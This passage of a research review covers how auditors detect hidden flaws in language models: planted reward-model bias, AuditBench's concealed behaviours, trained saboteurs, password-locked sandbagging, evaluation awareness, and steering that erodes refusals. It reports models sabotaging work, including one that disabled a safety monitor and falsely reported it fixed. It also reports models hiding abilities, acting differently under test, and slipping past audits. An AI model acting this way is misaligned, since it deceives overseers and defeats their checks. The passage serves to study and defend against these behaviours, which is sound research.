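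The two kinds of tool were also less distinct than they appear. The agents failed with a sparse autoencoder trained without the synthetic documents, but could succeed with one trained on the same data as the flawed model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that such an autoencoder may be little more than a complicated way to search the training data.

### Reading the objective without the training data

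To test what activations can add, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained a verbalizer and a sparse autoencoder on generic text only. The verbalizer's weights still contained some knowledge of the synthetic documents, because a verbalizer starts as a copy of the model under study. An agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then investigated the flawed model with different combinations of tools. The researchers chose Sonnet 4.6 because it had no knowledge of the original game.

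Agents with the verbalizer found the root cause without access to training data, which agents with earlier tools had not reliably done. In a typical successful run, the agent got the model to display a quirk, such as adding chocolate to a recipe, and ran the verbalizer over the response. Some of the resulting descriptions referred to the behaviour as a known reward-model bias. The verbalizer also raised the success rate of agents that could search all the training data. The sparse autoencoder did not reliably help in any configuration. It had features for individual quirks but none for the idea that connected them.

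Searching the right data worked at least as well as reading activations. Agents that could search only the pretraining text often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost immediately. Adding the verbalizer did not help them further. They did better than agents that could search all the data, which assumed that the flaw came from later training and spent most of their time looking there.

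The verbalizer had some help it would not have with an unknown flaw. The researchers placed it at a layer where earlier work had already found a feature for reward-model bias. Verbalizers trained at a layer two-thirds of the way through the model, the depth used in the paper's other quantitative tests, mentioned specific biases but not the reward model. An auditor who didn't know what to look for could easily have chosen the two-thirds layer. The researchers also revised the grading rubric from the earlier agent study because it gave too little credit for evidence from internals. The change seems fair, but it helps tools that produce such evidence. The verbalizer mainly helped agents explain quirks they had already seen, and did not significantly increase the number they found.

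### Fourteen flaws and thirteen sets of tools

AuditBench covers many more flaws. Sheshadri and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, which include flattering users, inventing citations and quietly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. They planted each behaviour in two ways, training some models on conversations that demonstrate it and others on documents that describe it. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess. The milder method used examples of answers that reveal nothing, and the stronger one also penalised answers that revealed the behaviour. Combining the behaviours and methods produced 56 models. According to Anthropic's post on the benchmark, models trained on documents had confessed on more than half of test prompts before this step, and the stronger method reduced confessions to under 2%.

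An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could always chat with the model, and most sets included one additional tool. The agent made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. Because this rule is generous, the differences between tools are more informative than the absolute success rates.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
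|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Starting the model's answer for it, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools were all black-box. Each gets text from the model in an unusual way, and each worked only when a helper model generated many varied prompts for it. Without the helper, the agent made little use of them. The agent never tried text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it.

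How much the white-box tools helped depended on how the researchers had trained the model. On models trained on documents and given the milder training against confession, the five white-box tools raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference on models trained on conversations with the same milder training. After the stronger training against confession, the agent's success rate was 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points lower with these tools than with chat alone. On the hardest group, which combined conversations with the stronger training, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

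Whether white-box tools helped depended on the flaw. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when someone discussed specific legislation. The agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, which pointed it to AI governance, and in 14 with activation oracles. With two of the black-box tools, it succeeded in 15. Another model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. No white-box tool helped the agent find this flaw. But when the agent had the model write the user's side of the conversation, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent found the flaw in 14 or 15 of 16 runs. Several of the white-box tools read activations only on 50 generic prompts, which may not have triggered a flaw tied to one kind of user.

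Steering towards honesty hurt the audits most. The steered models often confessed to flaws they did not have, and the agent wasted time on these false leads. The agent could see that steering changed the answers, but not whether it had revealed a real flaw or produced a false confession.

Text completion reached 86.6% on models trained on documents with the milder training against confession, and 82.6% on those with the stronger. A model that has learned from documents about its own flaw may well produce similar text when it continues raw text. If so, a black-box auditor can recover some of the training data without access to it, and some of the apparent success of black-box testing comes from the way the researchers planted the flaw.

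*Pando* (2026) objects that benchmarks like AuditBench don't limit the number of black-box queries or control how the model explains itself, so an auditor can often get the hidden information by asking enough questions. It proposes a fixed limit on queries and models whose behaviour follows a known decision tree, each trained to give faithful explanations, misleading ones or none. White-box methods then get credit only for improving on predictions made from the model's outputs.

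### Open sabotage and hidden ability

Black-box audits have done well when the flaw is obvious in the transcripts. For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work, without training them to hide it. They mixed these with two harmless versions and ran a scaled-down form of Anthropic's usual behavioural audit. One saboteur, asked to repair a crashing safety monitor, disabled the monitor's detection functions and reported the problem fixed.

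A human reviewer correctly identified all five models within two hours, while the automated auditor alone caught only one saboteur. The auditor usually flagged individual incriminating transcripts, but averaging and summarizing about 2,100 conversations obscured them. The outputs already contained the evidence for the other two saboteurs, but a person had to read them to find it.

A narrower flaw can leave much less evidence for an auditor to find. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), researchers gave models a secret loyalty to a particular principal. Black-box methods, including automated audits with Petri, did not detect the loyalty when the auditor didn't know who the principal was, and detection rose only modestly when the auditor did.

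Sandbagging is harder still to detect, because the only outward sign is a wrong answer. A model sandbags when it deliberately does worse on a test than it could, for example to hide a dangerous skill. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports a game that the UK AI Security Institute ran with FAR.AI and Anthropic. A red team of three or four people prepared five models. Two did worse on some tests unless the prompt contained a hidden password, and the other three did not sandbag. A blue team of similar size had to identify which models were sandbagging. The earlier game included no models without a planted flaw, so it could not measure false positives.

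The red team made the task hard for both kinds of auditor. Cedar, based on the 70-billion-parameter Llama, imitated an 8-billion-parameter Llama, so its mistakes looked like those of a weaker model. Oak underperformed only on hacking challenges, and its "password" was a change in the indentation of the prompt's list of tools. Among the benign models, Baobab overused double negatives and Maple sometimes switched languages while reasoning. Yew was the 8-billion-parameter Llama with extra layers that did nothing.

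In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use linear probes for deception. In the second phase, they had another 80 hours and could also fine-tune the models. The table gives their confidence that each model was sandbagging on at least one test.

| Model | Truth | After phase one | After phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging | 25% | 96% |
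| Oak | Sandbagging | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Innocent | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Innocent | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Innocent | 95% | 95% |

After the first phase, the blue team was right only about Oak and recommended deploying only Cedar. Taylor and colleagues suspect that the team exaggerated its confidence because the rules required at least 90% confidence on each sandbagger to win. Even allowing for this, the team, which had relied mostly on transcripts and prompting, ranked the models badly. It seemed suspicious when a prompt improved a model's score, but apparently random prompts could improve the scores of models that weren't sandbagging just as much.

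The probes had been more accurate about Cedar. They gave it high deception scores on many of the tests, and analysis after the game found that the scores were lower when Cedar had its password. But the team didn't trust the probes. Double negatives and repeated answer options also set them off on Baobab and Oak, as the red team had expected. Maple looked suspicious when the team compared it with a small set of ordinary conversations, but not when they used a larger, more varied set. The probes failed altogether on Oak, but the team's checks caught this, so the team didn't rely on the scores.

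This comparison favoured white-box methods in one respect. The rules let the red team train its models against black-box detectors, but not against probes or other white-box detectors. Against probes, it could only add behaviours that it guessed would confuse them, and these were enough to cause false alarms.

Fine-tuning was the most successful method. The team trained a model on a single correct answer to a test question and looked for a jump in its score. This fully restored Cedar's hidden performance. The team ran out of time to try it on Oak, but later analysis found that it would have exposed that model too, raising its score on the hacking test by about 35 points. Models with no planted flaw sometimes improved as well. Baobab gained 10 points on a difficult science test, so the team continued to suspect it. Such gains are welcome to an evaluator who only wants to know what a model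 can do, but they make it harder to decide whether the model was hiding something.

The result depended heavily on the red team's effort, as an easier trial game shows. In that game, the blue team caught one of two sandbaggers by analyzing transcripts and wrongly accused no other models. The two games included only ten models and one blue team, which is too few to calculate reliable error rates.

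### Steering a protected attribute

In auditing games, auditors look for an unknown flaw. Sometimes, though, an auditor already knows what to look for, such as whether a model that assesses loan applications uses the applicant's gender. The usual black-box test is to change the gender in the text and compare the answers. But a model can also infer gender from many other details, and auditors can't list them all.

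Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, change the concept inside the model instead. They remove explicit mentions of gender from the application or make them neutral, and then alter the activation h at one layer:

h′ = h − ρv̂ + λv

Here v is a steering vector for gender, and v̂ is v scaled to length one. ρ is how far the activation already lies along that direction, measured from the average for neutral text, so subtracting ρv̂ moves the activation to a neutral point. The researchers then vary λ from −1, the masculine end, to 1, the feminine end, in steps of 0.2. The sensitivity score is the slope of a straight line fitted to the model's answers. If the predicted chance of "bad credit" fell steadily from 35% at the masculine end to 25% at the feminine end, the score would be −5 percentage points. A model whose answers did not depend on gender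 would score close to zero.

The researchers tested this on four simulated decisions: criminal verdicts, credit scoring, university admissions and medical diagnosis. For admissions and diagnosis, steering and ordinary input changes both showed little bias in most models, so steering doesn't find bias everywhere. Their results differed more for credit and verdicts. When the researchers changed the stated gender of a loan applicant, Llama-3.1-8B's predictions of bad credit differed by 0.7 points. Steering gave a sensitivity of 5.1 points, with men more likely to get the bad rating. The first number is a difference between groups of prompts and the second is a slope along an internal direction, so the ratio between them means little.

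No one had planted these biases, so the researchers had no known answer to check the results against. Instead, they left gender out of the applications again and added first names from US birth records. With names that belong almost entirely to one sex, the gap for Llama rose to 4.3 points, in the same direction as steering had found. With a wider selection that included less strongly gendered names, the gap was only about half a point. The bias therefore appeared in the outputs too, but the obvious input change had not revealed it. In Qwen2.5-7B, steering revealed no more bias than the ordinary test did.

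The check also supports the claim that steering changed little else. Cyberey and colleagues measured how much steering and adding names each changed the influence of factors such as credit history on the decision. On a scale where 1 means that a factor explains all the variation in the answers, steering changed these influences by at most 0.01 and adding names by up to 0.07.

The verdicts are harder to interpret. The researchers gave the model a defendant's statement and asked it to convict or acquit. They varied the defendant's race by using dialect, by stating it outright, and by steering with vectors from two datasets. The table gives the resulting bias in conviction rates in percentage points, where a positive number means more convictions for Black defendants.

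| Model | Dialect changed | Race stated | Steering, dialect vector | Steering, second vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −1.4 | −14.4 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Ministral-8B | −0.3 | −7.8 | 6.6 | 6.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.9 | −6.4 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| Saul-7B, a legal model | 2.9 | −14.7 | 19.7 | 4.6 |

Cyberey and colleagues emphasise that the two steering vectors always agree on the direction of the bias, while the input changes can contradict each other. That is an advantage, but consistent answers can still be wrong. Stating the defendant's race had a large effect in the opposite direction in every model, so black-box testing did find a dependence on race, though a different one. A vector built from dialect may also reflect informality or other features of the text. For Saul-7B, the size of the bias depended heavily on the choice of vector, probably because the two came from different layers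 and had different scales. A regulator wanting to know how a model treats real defendants would still need to decide which of these changes most resembles the cases the model will be used on.

### Are planted flaws easier to find?

Planted flaws may be unusually easy to read in activations. AuditBench's models received short, narrow fine-tuning, which tends to change a small, readable part of what a model represents. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that a flaw that develops gradually over ordinary training may be more diffuse. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes more generally that it is unclear whether a tool that helps with implanted behaviours will help as much with natural ones.

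*The Model Organism Lottery* gives direct evidence that the method of planting a behaviour matters. It planted behaviours in several ways and tried to read them with four white-box techniques. The ranking of the training methods changed with the behaviour, the technique and the model's architecture. The one fairly general pattern was that "integrated" training often made the behaviour harder to read. If researchers compare tools using only one training method, the best-scoring tool may have come first because of that method.

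Whether access to internals helps also depends on the type of flaw. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), an AI agent looked for biases planted in clinical models, and using a white-box tool took two of its 15 turns. All three white-box tools helped it find racial bias, but steering reduced its success with age bias. Among the models with a gender bias, the Jacobian lens revealed less about the bias in those that kept more of their original conversational quality. This is a bad sign for audits of real models if natural flaws leave the rest of a model's behaviour intact.

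Natural flaws could also be easier to find. Cedar learned to imitate a weaker model without having to decide when or why to do so. A model that sandbagged for reasons of its own might have to plan how to do it, and Taylor and colleagues think this could leave traces in its written reasoning or its activations. They accept that such a model might also adapt to resist the audit, which would make fine-tuning less effective than it was on Cedar.

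Access to the training data is especially useful in the reward-model game, because the synthetic documents describe the flaw in words and an auditor can find the explanation by searching for the right phrase. A verbalizer may also benefit, since the model has learned a name for its behavior. Both methods might do worse if the flaw came from thousands of slightly wrong rewards, because no document would describe it.

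Access to the training data can still be valuable when the flaw is natural. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in other languages, and the verbalizer's descriptions of its activations suggested that the model had become fixated on the user's supposed native language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used these descriptions to guide a search of the training data, which they needed to confirm the cause. They found prompts that someone had translated into English while leaving the answers in the original language.

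## Experiments that steer models into treating a test as real use

An evaluator who suspects that a model behaves well only because it recognises a test can use paired prompts to find a direction in the model's activations that represents "this is a test", subtract it and rerun the evaluation. If the model attempts blackmail in 5% of normal runs and 20% of steered ones, recognising the test may have reduced its blackmail attempts, but the increase alone does not establish this.

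Anthropic has steered Claude models into treating tests as real use before release, and Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) recommends that outside evaluators be able to do the same wherever a developer does it internally. What such an experiment shows depends on what else the steering vector changes in the model.

### A model that writes different code in tests

To check the method, researchers need a model whose behaviour outside tests they already know. For *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed* (2025), Hua, Qin and colleagues trained a model to write Python type hints when it is being evaluated but not when it is deployed. Type hints are optional notes about what kind of data a function expects, so they are harmless and easy to count. The model also learned to treat any interaction with a certain fictional evaluation company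 as a test. According to Donnelly and colleagues, steering the model towards deployment reduced its use of type hints. Hua and colleagues could tell that this was the right change because they had trained the model not to write type hints when deployed.

The steering vector came from the model as it was before this training, when it had not yet been trained to associate tests with type hints. In the finished model, test prompts also prepare the model to write type hints, so a vector made from it could contain a "type hints" component. Subtracting that vector might suppress the hints directly without changing whether the model represents the prompt as a test.

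An evaluator of a real model may not have a version from before the flaw appeared, and a vector from a much earlier version may not match the current model. Heidari and colleagues measured the cosine between directions from successive checkpoints of two Olmo models (1 means identical, 0 means perpendicular). The directions from the raw pretrained models had cosines of only about 0.72 and 0.83 with those from later checkpoints. After the first round of fine-tuning, the direction hardly changed, with cosines of at least 0.998, so in these two models a vector taken early in fine-tuning would have been almost the same as one taken at the end.

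### Telling the model instead

An evaluator could also tell the model that it isn't being tested. Donnelly and colleagues compared this with steering in their planted-flaw model, which puts a section sign in its answer when it recognises an evaluation. Their best vector came from the same 16 prompt pairs that Hua and colleagues used, and they added it at six layers. The table gives the percentage of answers containing the sign.

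| Prompts | No steering | Told "in deployment" | Vector towards deployment | Told "not an evaluation" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 99.7 | 98.3 | 90.6 | 0.1 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 99.9 | 97.9 | 79.1 | 0.5 |
| BBH (reasoning puzzles) | 63.2 | 61.0 | 37.9 | 0.9 |
| SG-Bench (jailbreak attempts) | 19.8 | 15.7 | 6.8 | 0.4 |
| WildChat (real user chats) | 14.8 | 7.6 | 0.9 | 0.2 |

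The vector did better than the "in deployment" prompt on all 14 datasets in the comparison. But it was far less effective than the "not an evaluation" prompt on exam-style questions. The model recognised tests most often on those questions, so steering may be least effective where evaluators most need it. The researchers chose the steering settings partly by using other WildChat prompts, so the last row probably overstates how well the vector works.

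The comparison may also overstate how well prompting works. This model had learned a rule about evaluations from documents, and nothing in its training gave it a reason to distrust a system prompt. A model trying to pass a test might disregard an evaluator's statement that there was no test.

The vector that steered best was a poor detector. It predicted the section sign no better than guessing when read just before the model began reasoning, with a median AUROC of 0.485 over four benchmarks. So an evaluator can't choose a steering vector by how well it detects tests, and a vector that steers well may be useless for checking whether the steering worked.

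### Three reasoning models that moved in different directions

The type hints and the section sign were harmless, but in *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) studied harmful requests. They used three open-weight reasoning models that they had not trained to behave differently in tests. The conference version is titled *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, after people's tendency to change their behaviour when they know someone is watching.

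Abdelnabi and Salem began with 2,587 pairs of harmful requests. One request in each pair named a plausible website or organisation, and the other named an obviously invented one. A second language model picked out passages of reasoning that mentioned a possible test and passages that only worked on the task. They averaged the activations over each passage and trained a linear probe to tell the two kinds apart. The probe classified new passages correctly 93% to 95% of the time.

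To steer, they edited weights instead of adding a vector to the activations. They found the 800 rows of the MLP weight matrices that were most closely aligned with the probe's direction m, and changed each row w:

w becomes w + αm

A neuron in the MLP computes w · x from its input x, so the edit adds α(m · x) to the result. The edit therefore has more effect when the input lies further along the test direction, whereas an ordinary steering vector adds the same amount for every input.

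As intended, the edits reduced mentions of being evaluated in the written reasoning on HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, from between 7% and 23% to zero in all three models. To test the effect on behaviour, Abdelnabi and Salem wrote 150 pairs of tasks that asked the model to do something harmful with a tool. One pair asked for a forged transcript, from Stanford University in one task and from "Test University" in the other. They counted a task as executed if the model filled in the tool call. The table gives the percentage of tasks executed.

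| Model and task | Steered to be less aware | Unmodified | Steered to be more aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B, real name | 28.8 | 36.2 | 56.3 |
| QwQ-32B, invented name | 53.0 | 69.7 | 85.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, real name | 41.8 | 20.1 | 22.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, invented name | 68.0 | 37.5 | 42.2 |
| Distill-Qwen-32B, real name | 9.4 | 12.0 | 27.5 |
| Distill-Qwen-32B, invented name | 15.4 | 20.8 | 40.2 |

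When steering made the models less aware of being tested, Qwen3 carried out about twice as many harmful tasks, while the other two models carried out fewer. A model that suspects a test may behave better because it is on guard, but it may also be more willing to help because it thinks nothing is at stake. The unmodified models were all more willing to forge documents for an invented university than for a real one. An evaluator therefore can't correct for test awareness by assuming that real behaviour will be worse.

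Abdelnabi and Salem conclude that hidden reasoning about tests had been suppressing harmful actions in Qwen3. They may be right, but the doubling is weaker evidence for this than it seems. Qwen3 also complied slightly more when they steered it to be more aware, so some of the increase might come from disturbing the model in either direction. The edits also differed in size, with α going as far as −0.35 for less awareness but staying below 0.07 for more. On HarmBench and the original harmful requests, steering didn't significantly change how often the judge model rated the task as carried out. Abdelnabi and Salem suspect that the judge was bad at recognising partial refusals, which is why they switched to tool calls.

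### Steering a model that was told to fail

In Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, the hidden behaviour was sandbagging. The model was Llama-3.3-70B, and the test consisted of 1,000 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and hacking. Llama got 58.6% of them right normally and 15.6% when a prompt told it to underperform. The researchers then steered it and measured how much of the lost accuracy came back:

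recovery = (steered accuracy − 15.6) / (58.6 − 15.6)

The probe separated test prompts from deployment prompts with an AUROC of 0.816, against 0.517 for random directions and 0.584 for a classifier that used only prompt length. It also classified between 37% and 100% of the prompts in four deception datasets as tests, although it sometimes classified real users' maths questions as tests too. But steering with probe directions recovered less than 5% of the lost accuracy, compared with up to 25% for steering with sparse autoencoder features and 83% for adding a sentence about deployment to the prompt.

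The 25% recovery is only slightly higher than random guessing would produce. The questions have four options, so guessing would get about 25% right, which is a 22% recovery by the formula above. One of the control features, for Japanese emoticons and cutesy text, recovered 21.8%. Steering could have produced nearly all of the improvement just by stopping the model from deliberately picking wrong answers, without restoring any knowledge. Nguyen and colleagues say they can't tell whether the features changed the model's beliefs or only added targeted noise.

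They suspect that the probe directions failed because Llama was following a prompt's instruction to sandbag, without using its sense of being tested. Removing its belief that it is being evaluated gives it no reason to disobey the prompt. *Eval awareness steering detects the test not the sabotage*, a post about a smaller Llama model, draws the same distinction in its title. The direction in that post detected test framing with an AUROC of about 0.81.

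The extra sentence may not work on more capable models either. Nguyen and colleagues point out that an explicit statement about deployment could make a realistic scenario look more artificial, and that a scheming model could recognise the sentence and ignore it.

### Editing the written reasoning

Researchers can also edit what a model has written in its reasoning about being tested, then let it continue. Apollo Research did this with OpenAI's o3 in a joint project on scheming, and measured how often the model took covert actions (misbehaviour that it concealed). When the researchers removed reasoning that mentioned an evaluation, the rate rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such reasoning, it fell from 24.5% to 18.6%.

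The two starting rates differ, presumably because researchers can only remove test-related reasoning from runs that contain it. If so, removal made the test-aware runs about as bad as the others, while insertion closed only about half the gap between the two groups. A sentence in the reasoning may therefore be only part of what differs when the model recognises the test. These results are still good evidence that the written thought matters, because both edits moved the rate in the expected direction and neither used a steering vector, which might have damaged the model.

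This may not hold for other models. Donnelly and colleagues cite Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026), who added or removed stated awareness in open-weight reasoning models and found at most small effects on the models' answers.

A model can also write the deleted thought again. Zhuang and Aranguri (2026), in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, cut off the reasoning of Qwen3-32B just before a sentence about being tested and let the model continue. In 66% of the continuations, it returned to the same kind of idea, often in the next sentence. The prompt and the earlier reasoning were apparently enough to produce the idea. Aranguri and Bloom had earlier found that in Kimi K2.5, a larger open-weight model, the sentence itself caused the change in compliance. So if deleting the text changes nothing, recognising the test may have no effect, or the model may have recognised it again.

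Editing a model's written reasoning can't remove its awareness of a test if it never wrote that awareness down. Montoya, Haskins and Adams studied this in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, using models trained to use type hints more often in tests. They resampled the reasoning until it contained no detectable mention of an evaluation. A Nemotron model still used type hints 7 percentage points more often in test-like prompts than in matched deployment-like ones, and a smaller Qwen model used them 65 points more often. In a separate small experiment, *Measuring non verbalised eval awareness* found type hints about half the time after the model had stopped mentioning the test. These results show that the behaviour can persist after the words are removed, but they are weak evidence of how often other models act on unstated awareness, because these models were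 trained to have the habit.

*Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* (ICML 2026) comes closer to explaining how. The researchers took a model trained to act differently in tests and split the usual test direction into two parts, one for recognising the situation and one for choosing an action. Steering along the recognition part produced more of the test behaviour without a proportional increase in statements about being tested. Further experiments suggested that when the model writes down that it is being tested, this then reinforces the change in behaviour. That would fit the o3 results, in which editing the text had a real but perhaps incomplete effect.

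### Was the model hiding something?

When steering makes a model behave worse, one explanation is that the model had been behaving well because it believed it was being tested, and steering revealed how it would otherwise behave. The type-hint model is the clearest case, because its makers knew how it would otherwise behave. The o3 experiment makes the same explanation plausible for a model that no one had trained to behave differently in tests. Researchers still lack an experiment in which the behaviour is harmful and they know how often the model does it in real use.

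A rival explanation is that the vector also encodes caution or suspicion of the user. A model that wonders whether someone is testing its boundaries has usually noticed something odd about the request. In one of the passages that Abdelnabi and Salem used as examples of test awareness, the model decides to "stay firm and refuse". A probe trained on such passages could easily learn some of the refusal along with the awareness. Steering against the resulting vector would then make the model less suspicious of everyone, including real users with bad intentions. The deployed model isn't steered and would still be suspicious of those users, so the steered result would exaggerate the danger.

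Caution can't explain all of the results, because QwQ and Distill-Qwen became more likely to refuse when Abdelnabi and Salem made them less aware of being tested. But it fits Qwen3's results, which look most like hidden misbehaviour. Zhuang and Aranguri also cite evidence that directions for suppressing test awareness overlap with directions for the user's intent.

Read and colleagues (2026) found that unrelated control vectors can have effects as large as those of vectors designed to suppress test awareness. Suppose that steering against awareness raises the rate of attempted blackmail from 5% to 20%, and an unrelated vector of the same size raises it to 17%. Only 3 of the 15 percentage points would then be specific to the awareness vector.

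The ICML study found a related problem when it compared nine ways of building a steering vector for Kimi-K2.5. Of the four taken from Anthropic's reports on Claude models, only one worked on Kimi. It contrasted fiction with reality, and it changed harmfulness along with evaluation awareness. A new vector could raise or lower awareness, and it reduced harm at every strength. The researchers take this as a sign that the vector captures talk about evaluation, not harmfulness. The result also means that awareness alone can't explain the drop in harm, since harm fell whether awareness went up or down.

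Part of the difficulty is that a model can suspect different kinds of test. Zhuang and Aranguri ran Qwen3-32B 500 times on each of 55 harmful prompts, chosen because they produced the most talk of testing. The model refused 35% of the time when it didn't mention a test, 43% when it thought the user was testing its abilities, and 80% when it thought the user was testing its safety. These figures don't establish that the thought caused the refusals, because a prompt that looks more dangerous may both attract more refusals and suggest a safety test.

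They then steered the model with the vector from Hua and colleagues. Steering towards "test" mostly produced thoughts about tests of ability. Among runs that mentioned a test, the share that mentioned only ability as its purpose rose from 29% to 57%, and the share that mentioned only safety fell from 44% to 19%. Steering the other way lowered both shares somewhat and left many more runs in which the model mentioned a test without saying what it was for. Two evaluators could therefore report the same reduction in test awareness after removing quite different thoughts. The shares only cover runs that still mentioned a test, so we can't tell from them whether steering changed the model's idea of the test or just made some ideas less likely to appear.

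OpenAI has described model reasoning that refers to "the evaluation" and "the training environment" as though they were the same, and uses "reward", "grade" and "score" more or less interchangeably. If steering removes such a model's belief that it is in a safety test but not its expectation of a grade, its behaviour may be no closer to its behaviour with real users.

The vector also depends on how the evaluator words the prompts. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) wrote six announcements of an evaluation and six descriptions of deployment, then paired them to build 36 directions for each of ten small open-weight models. The task text stayed the same across wordings. Two directions built from the same wording but different tasks were almost identical, with a cosine of 0.9995, while directions built from different wordings had a cosine of about 0.37. Pushing a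 model 10 units along one of these directions would therefore move it only about 3.7 units along another.

Noël measured how well these directions detect tests, not how well they steer, and the largest model studied had only 7 billion parameters. But most steering experiments build their vectors the same way, and many use a single set of prompts. If a model behaves worse under a vector built from one wording of the prompts but not under a vector built from another, the change may reflect the wording more than behavior the model suppresses during tests.

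## Unintended effects of steering on safety and capability

A steering vector meant to remove a model's belief that it is being tested can have other effects, such as changing how readily the model refuses harmful requests. Side effects also matter in public use, where a developer might steer a model to refuse fewer harmless requests or answer in a fixed format. Whether it is used for testing or by the public, a steered model needs its own safety tests, because steering changes the activations that its refusals depend on.

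### Harmless vectors and weaker refusals

In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) built steering vectors from harmless data and measured their effect on refusals in three open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. For a compliance vector, they paired 100 everyday instructions with short openings that either agreed to help or declined, and found the main direction separating the two. For a format vector, they compared 400 prompts with and without a request for JSON, a standard data format. As intended, the compliance vector reduced Gemma-7B's refusals of harmless requests from 18% to 1%, and the format vector raised the share of valid JSON by 6 to 13 percentage points, depending on the model.

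The steering vectors also made the models more likely to answer harmful requests. On the 400 requests in HarmBench, the compliance vector raised Llama-3-8B's rate of harmful answers from 2% to 38.5%. The format vector raised Llama-2-7B's from 0% to 11.5%, although the data used to create it had nothing to do with safety. The paper also reports success rates above 80% when steering is combined with an automated attack, but that attack already succeeded 77% of the time against unsteered Llama-2. Adding the compliance vector raised this to 95%, and adding the format vector raised it to about 89%.

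The compliance results may overstate the effect a careful developer would see. Xiong and colleagues chose the vector's strength to combine good answers to harmless questions with a low refusal rate on harmful ones. A developer who wanted to keep those refusals would probably have steered less. The results also depend on which classifier grades the answers. On another set of harmful prompts, compliance steering lowered Llama-3's refusal rate from 25% to 11% according to one classifier, and from 86% to 30% according to a second. According to the second classifier, the format vector lowered refusals by only 3 to 5 percentage points in each model.

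On harmless questions, the compliance vector improved all three models' win rates against a reference model, so an ordinary quality check would have missed the problem.

Li, Fastowski and colleagues found similar effects with vectors for traits such as sycophancy, openness and self-awareness (*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, 2026). They tested six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters on 100 harmful requests. Without an attack, steering typically changed the rate of harmful answers by less than 15 percentage points. Under two simple attacks, it often raised the rate by more than 30 points, and by as much as 57.

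Some vectors made the models safer, lowering attack success rates by up to 50 points. A trait's name was a poor predictor of whether steering towards it would make a model safer. Steering towards sycophancy generally made models easier to attack, as one might expect, but steering towards coordinating with other AI systems made them harder to attack. A model that gives fewer harmful answers can also refuse more harmless requests. Such refusals rose sharply in the Qwen models under a vector for opposing LGBTQ rights.

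### Overlap with the refusal direction

Both teams think that steering vectors interfere with the part of the model's computation that leads to a refusal. Xiong and colleagues describe a simple version of this idea. Suppose a model refuses when a harmfulness score, w · h, is above some threshold. Steering changes the score to

w · (h + αv) = w · h + α(w · v)

If the threshold for refusal is 2, the model refuses a harmful request that scores 3. Adding a vector with w · v = −0.8 at strength 1.5 lowers the score to 1.8, so the model answers. It would still refuse a request that scored 5, because the same vector would lower that score only to 3.8. Li and colleagues found that steering has a larger effect under attack, which would follow if an attack brings more requests close to the threshold.

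Xiong and colleagues have two kinds of evidence for this explanation. First, steering changed the models' predictions most over the first few tokens of an answer, where a model starts either to refuse or to help, and an answer that begins helpfully tends to continue that way. Second, the researchers plotted the activations of harmful and harmless prompts on a two-dimensional map, and steering moved about 60% of the harmful prompts across the line between the groups, whichever vector they used. They treat the map as an illustration. It can't be a good measure of the danger, because in Llama-3 the two vectors moved similar shares of prompts, but one cut refusals by 56 points and the other by 3, according to the same classifier.

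Li and colleagues tested the idea more directly. They built a refusal direction by subtracting the average activation on harmless instructions from the average on harmful ones. They then measured the cosine between this direction and each steering vector, and checked how well it predicted the vector's effect on attack success. Finally, they removed the overlap:

v⊥ = v − (v · r̂)r̂

Here r̂ is the refusal direction scaled to length one. For example, if v is (3, 4) and r̂ is (1, 0), this leaves (0, 4). The table gives the results under one of the attacks. The average shifts are smaller than the figures above because they include weak steering and vectors that had little effect.

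| Model | Average shift in attack success (points) | Variation explained by overlap | Reduction in shift after removing overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B | 1.4 | 2% | 2% |
| Llama 7B | 2.8 | 87% | 24% |
| Gemma 7B | 5.6 | 87% | 17% |
| Qwen 7B | 13.5 | 85% | 17% |
| Qwen 14B | 20.6 | 91% | 16% |
| Qwen 32B | 12.7 | 88% | 20% |

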